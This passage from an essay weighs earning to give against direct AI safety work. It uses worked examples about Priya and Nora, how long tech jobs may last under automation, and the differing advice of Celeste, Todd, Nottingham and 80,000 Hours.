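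The company pays Priya's salary with money that would not otherwise have gone to charity. If it created a post especially for her, her salary would cost the field's donors nothing, and she should take the job as long as her work did more good than the donations she would otherwise have made. But MATS found that some larger organisations had internal limits on staff numbers that kept them from growing even when they had room for more people. If Priya fills one of a fixed number of posts, she displaces another candidate.

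High pay probably makes the next-best candidate better, because it attracts many skilled engineers. If that candidate would be 97% as good as Priya, hiring her adds only 3 units, less than the 4 units her lost donations would have bought. A company may also do some of the work for commercial reasons, whoever it hires. So a well-paid safety post has a low opportunity cost but may have a small effect, and both matter when an engineer decides whether to take it.

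Some engineers at AI companies can change roles without leaving the company. Anthropic advertises the same salary range for alignment research as for training reward models, so an engineer who moved between the two might keep the same pay and shares and donate as much. If so, the move would not reduce donations to the field, and the engineer's main question would be whether the safety team could find someone just as good.

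### How long the earnings will last

These calculations compare a single year, but engineers may not be able to earn high salaries for a whole career. Lydia Nottingham argues that someone with an ordinary tech job in London could donate from their salary for only about two to six years before cheaper AI labour replaced them. A person who had hoped to give $1 million over a lifetime might then give less than $100,000–300,000. Nottingham thinks it would be better to take bigger risks or help prepare for a world with much more capable AI.

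The estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't draw on data about how fast companies are replacing engineers. The blogger Nottingham was answering found the argument about Anthropic's money convincing but doubted that such a rapid transformation was coming. Still, even a moderate risk of losing the job shortens the time someone can expect to earn. If an engineer's job has the same chance h of disappearing at the end of each year, it will last 1/h years on average. A 5% chance gives 20 years, while Nottingham's range of two to six years corresponds to a yearly chance of between 50% and 17%.

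For Priya, two years of earning would mean $400,000 in donations and six years would mean $1.2 million, compared with $6 million over thirty years. A shorter earning career doesn't automatically make the nonprofit the better choice, because her safety work might end just as soon. At λ = 10 with a candidate who is 90% as good, her donations add 20 units a year and her work adds 10. If both jobs last four years, earning adds twice as much, and the nonprofit job would have to last more than eight years to add more in total.

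Experienced engineers may stay in demand longer than Nottingham expects. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their work had completely changed in three years, and that agents were starting to write entire features. Senior engineers got more from these tools than juniors did. If companies need people who can direct and check AI systems, demand for senior engineers could hold steady or grow while other jobs disappear. But MATS was interviewing people about AI safety jobs, so this is only indirect evidence about pay in the rest of the industry.

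Junior safety jobs may not last longer than ordinary tech jobs, since the same employers expected to need fewer people for them within two to five years. A junior engineer can't escape automation by moving to a safety organisation to run other people's experiments. They would do better to choose the job that teaches them to set a research direction, judge the results or lead a team. Nottingham makes a similar exception for tech jobs that build judgement, leadership and deep knowledge of advanced AI systems.

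Pay could fall even if the jobs remain. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies pay huge sums for a researcher partly because they fear what they would lose if a rival hired that person. This extra pay goes to whichever skill is scarcest, and it would shrink if another skill became the bottleneck or companies ran short of cash. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend over $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, so salaries depend on whether that spending continues. Estimating twenty years of earnings by multiplying this year's offer by twenty assumes that it will.

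An engineer who loses a job to AI stops receiving a salary but keeps any shares they already own. Shares in the companies selling AI might rise as those companies replace workers, which could let the engineer keep donating after their working life ends. Nottingham includes such shares among the things worth having before a rapid transformation. Holding them is a gamble, though, because a fall in AI companies' value could reduce the engineer's pay and savings at the same time.

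When someone has only a few years to earn, the order of the jobs can matter as much as the choice between them. Suppose Priya could earn only during the next four years, while the nonprofit job would be available throughout the next eight, and the next-best candidate would be 90% as good as she is. If λ stays at 10, four years of earning followed by four of safety work add 80 + 40 = 120 units, compared with 80 for eight years of safety work. If new donations reduce λ to 2 after two years, she should switch to safety work then, because her donations would add only 4 units a year and her work would still add 10. Her two years of earning and six of safety work would add 100 units in total.

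That plan depends on Priya being able to get the nonprofit job when she wants it. If the most important work has to happen in the next two years, or she needs a year to learn it, the safety work she gives up by waiting could be worth more than her donations. She can reduce that risk by doing small safety projects while still in industry and asking the nonprofit each year whether it would still hire her.

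## Whether earning should be the default for most people

Priya could do well in either job because industry and safety organisations both want her skills. Most people who worry about AI risk could earn a decent but not huge salary, and don't know whether any safety organisation would hire them.

In the winter of 2025–26, the blogger Celeste argued that people like this should usually earn to give. The idea comes from *The Pledge*, in which Scott Alexander writes that money is the strongest tool most people have for changing the world, and makes exceptions only for geniuses and saints. But Alexander asks readers to give away 10% of what they already earn. He compares this with voting, carpooling and eating vegan food, and doesn't discuss choosing a career for its salary. Celeste turned the idea into career advice by telling readers to get very good at something, find a well-paid job doing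 it, and donate.

Celeste gives the example of a tech worker in London who lives on €45,000 a year. If she takes home €55,000 after tax, she can donate €10,000. If she becomes good enough to take home €100,000, she can donate €55,000. Because her living costs stay the same, her donations grow more than fivefold while her take-home pay less than doubles.

### The case for earning

The argument needs three premises:

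1. People differ enormously in how much they achieve in direct work, so a typical person would add little.
2. There are few posts, so most people who want one won't get it.
3. A modest donation still does some good.

One argument for making earning the default is that differences between individuals matter less among donors than among workers. A hundred gifts of $20,000 buy as much as one gift of $2 million, but a hundred mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would, and each of them needs a post and a supervisor.

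But the shortage of posts and differences in talent are poor reasons not to apply. Suppose Nora could donate $20,000 a year, which would buy 2 units of safety work at λ = 10 units per $100,000. She has a 3% chance of getting a post in which she would produce 50 units a year more than the next-best candidate. If she took a month off to apply, she would lose donations worth about 0.17 units. Taking the post would mean giving up the 2 units her donations buy, so the expected gain is 3% of 48 units, or 1.44 units for each year she would keep the job, and she should apply. If she would produce only 5 units more than the next-best candidate, the expected gain would fall to 0.09 units a year, and she would have to keep the job for nearly two years for applying to break even. If she applied in the evenings instead, she wouldn't lose any donations by applying.

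A software developer at a charity made a similar point in reply to Celeste. The developer was confident that better candidates existed but had never applied, and that any extra money those people were donating didn't make up for it.

Celeste also made an exception for AI safety in a footnote, arguing that anyone who thinks the problem matters at all probably thinks it matters a lot, and that the field needs very good people in a way that money can't simply solve. Another reader suggested why causes might differ. Vaccinating children against malaria mostly takes money, because almost anyone can learn to give the injections. It is much harder to know whether more money or more people would help with an unsolved technical problem. Celeste's exception covers only "very good people", though, so it leaves open what everybody else should do.

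### Nottingham's reply

In reply to Celeste, Nottingham questioned how long tech jobs will last. Nottingham also argued that earnings are as unequal as research talent, and that a young person should therefore plan to earn to give only if they are aiming for very large lifetime donations.

Inequality alone doesn't support that conclusion. Nora's $20,000 buys the same amount of work however much a billionaire earns, unless the billionaire funds the same projects. But unequal earnings give her a reason to consider riskier jobs. Ten years in a steady job would let her donate $200,000, while a start-up with a 2% chance of letting her donate $20 million has an expected donation of $400,000. 80,000 Hours is unsure how strongly to recommend trying to get extremely rich, though, partly because rich people may be tempted to act unethically to protect their fortunes.

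The stronger objection is that billionaires may fund the same projects, because Anthropic's staff and founders have pledged so much. This has become more plausible since the exchange, although Pollard reports that nonprofits aren't counting on an immediate windfall.

Nottingham also thinks that creating a useful job does much more good than taking one that already exists. One could start an organisation with money from investors who would not otherwise have funded such work, or take an academic post that wasn't achieving much and use it for valuable research. The new lecturer doesn't take a job from anyone else in AI safety, and the university pays the salary, so in the rule v > λ(e + w), w is zero for the field's donors.

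One of Celeste's readers cited an estimate that each full-time member of a new charity's team does as much good as donating $400,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, with a range of $220,000 to $720,000. The estimate comes from a model of a typical founder on a selective training programme, so it provides little evidence about people the programme would reject.

Todd is more cautious about founding organisations. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on Cognitive Revolution, he agrees that a really good new organisation can raise money quickly, but thinks founding one probably isn't right for most people. He also suspects that entrepreneurs undervalue joining an existing organisation, because making it 5% more effective is less satisfying than building something new. If the existing organisation produces 1,000 units a year, a 5% improvement adds 50 units, which is more than the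 40 expected from a new organisation with a one-in-five chance of producing 200.

Celeste accepted the point about Anthropic's money and called the one about creating jobs "super good", but objected that the rest of the reply assumed an imminent singularity, meaning a sudden transformation of society by AI. This objection weakens the claim that tech workers have only a few years left to earn, but does little against the other points. The Anthropic money depends on the company's share price and its staff's intentions, and a lecturer could redirect a university post even if AI progress stopped. If Celeste is right to doubt the forecast, Nora can donate for decades, but each donation may still buy less than it used to.

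### People below the hiring bar

In Todd's model of comparative advantage, even Dave, who is worse than Carlie at both direct work and earning, has something useful to contribute. This can sound like a promise to everyone, but it depends on the model's assumptions that the community can use anyone's work and that money always buys more of it.

Suppose Nora applies for research jobs for a year and gets no offers. She would produce 15 units a year, but supervising her would reduce a senior researcher's output by 20 units, so an organisation should turn her down even if she offered to work unpaid. If she earns instead, her donations add 2 units a year at λ = 10.

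If new donors then reduce λ to 1, her donations add 0.2 units. Earning is still her comparative advantage, because 0.2 is better than −5, but it achieves very little. The table shows how her best option depends on both conditions.

| Can Nora get a post she would fill well? | Would her donations fund good work? | Premise that fails | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | None | Earn to give |
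| Yes | Yes | She can't expect to get a post | Compare v with λ(e + w) |
| Yes | No | She can't expect to get a post, and modest donations still do good | Direct work |
| No | No | Modest donations still do good | Look beyond the usual employers and charities |

Nora may not stay below the bar. If she needed only half as much supervision, hiring her would add 5 units instead of losing 5. Projects with clear goals should be easier to supervise, and there are now more of them. In an interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic lists 39 projects he would like to see, some of them non-technical, and describes a large supply of work that people could start immediately. However, somebody still has to pay for each project and take charge of it before there are jobs to fill.

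If neither a job nor a donation looks useful at one organization, Nora can check whether the same is true at others. Todd told SuperDataScience that 80,000 Hours is fully funded and doesn't need donations. But in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, he rejected the idea that money can't do anything in AI. His example was METR, which had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. More money would help it pay for computing and compete for engineers who could earn huge salaries elsewhere. METR's problem is partly a shortage of people, so the example supports donating only if higher pay would attract them. But METR refuses money from AI companies, which makes Nora's donation harder to replace.

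Nora could also donate to another cause. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical graduate who gave 10% of their income to the Against Malaria Foundation could save about 40 lives over a career. Todd has noticed that some people donate to that charity even though they think AI is the most pressing problem. He thinks this makes sense only if the returns to money and talent differ quite extremely between causes. Such a difference is possible. If Nora thinks a dollar for AI safety does five times as much good as a dollar for malaria when λ is 10, donating to malaria becomes the better choice for her once λ falls below 2.

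Or she could work somewhere that doesn't specialise in AI safety. A government department or university has its own hiring standards, and she might meet them. She would also need enough freedom there to do useful work. An engineer at an ordinary AI company who spends the day on research that the manager doesn't want may not keep the job for long.

### Moving into AI risk work within months

Todd was much more optimistic about direct work than Celeste was. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described people making dramatic career changes within months, and thought people without a technical background could do it too. He pointed to shortages in operations, communications, policy and government, and saw a need for lawyers, economists and historians.

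His plan has much the same steps as the small tests of fit that Alice could try, from reading and conversations to applications and public projects. He also suggests asking people in the field what to do in the next three months to have the best chance of getting a particular job.

*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes how its author left a software engineering job in 2023, expecting to need several years to find a useful position, and found one in three months. The author thinks entering AI policy is fairly easy for people who take initiative and accept some trade-offs, but warns that this experience might not apply to anyone else.

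Successful cases like this show that a quick move is possible, but not how likely it is. If 2,000 people tried and 5% succeeded, Todd could meet a hundred people who had changed careers within months while 1,900 others were still looking. He acknowledged that many of the jobs are very competitive. A shortage of operations staff doesn't make operations jobs easy to get.

Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend one or two years learning a useful skill in a start-up, a government job or another cause. He calculates that if someone spends a year becoming 20% more productive, the extra output makes up for that year's lost work in about five years. Someone just below the hiring bar could gain much more. If training raised Nora's output from 15 units to 40, and she needed the same supervision, hiring her would add a net 20 units instead of losing 5.

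People can also stay in their current jobs and help by donating, explaining AI risk to others, or building political support for a pause in AI development. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, summarises Todd's core message as the claim that almost anyone can help. This is more plausible than the claim that almost anyone can get hired to work on AI safety.

80,000 Hours' current page on earning to give takes a position between Celeste's and Todd's. 80,000 Hours doesn't think earning to give is usually the best way to have an impact, but thinks many people should at least consider it. Earning to give may suit people who would excel in a well-paid job, can't find a suitable direct job, or already earn well and don't want to change. It can also suit people who want to build skills for later, or who are very unsure which problem matters most, because they can redirect their donations. This is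 compatible with Todd's advice, since he thinks people who can manage a career change do more good by making it than by donating.

Some of the disagreement is about what "default" means. In *How Good Is Earning To Give, Relatively?* (2013), Kaufman treated earning to give as a standard that every other option had to beat, and left open how many would. 80,000 Hours also recommends using it as a baseline. Nora can estimate what her $20,000 a year would achieve and take a direct job only if it would achieve more. Recommending this comparison is much easier to defend than telling most people to stop looking for direct work.

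Someone who already has a decent job would do much the same at first whether they followed Celeste or Todd. They would keep the job, donate, and spend their evenings learning and applying. A student has a harder choice, because the best-paid first job may not teach the skills that safety organisations need.

### Why general advice misleads people

Celeste was partly reacting to a conference where many people seemed to want jobs in effective altruism. One reader pointed out that people who earn to give may be busy with their careers and less likely to attend. Advice based on the people at a conference can therefore correct a mistake that most of the wider audience isn't making.

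80,000 Hours has for years had a problem with people seeking jobs they can't get. According to *The career and the community*, the organization's shift from earning to give to talent gaps led talented people, especially recent graduates, to look for such jobs, and some became disillusioned with the movement.

In 2019, a writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours described other readers who had stopped seeing the point of donating. They had concluded that earning to give was bad for almost everyone, or that the community had no use for more money. 80,000 Hours believed neither, and still thought earning to give was best for a substantial number of people. It had been trying to correct readers who thought it was best for everyone, but the misunderstanding was most common among people who had never thought that.

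Suppose two readers should both give equal weight to earning and direct work, which is 50 on a scale from 0 (only earning) to 100 (only direct work). One starts at 20 and the other at 60. An article in favour of direct work moves each of them up by 30 points. The first reader ends up at 50, but the second goes from 10 points too high to 40 points too high, so their combined error is still 40 points. Repeating the message makes this worse, because an organisation's closest followers hear it most often and probably needed it least.

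Writers can avoid this by advising a single person. *Dear self we need to talk about ambition* is Elizabeth's advice to her past self, the only person she is sure it suits. An organisation with a large audience can't do that, but it can state who its advice is for and what would change it. Todd's advice is more useful to an accountant who has never thought of applying to a safety organisation, while Celeste's is more useful to someone who has been rejected repeatedly for two years and feels that earning a salary and donating monthly would be a failure.
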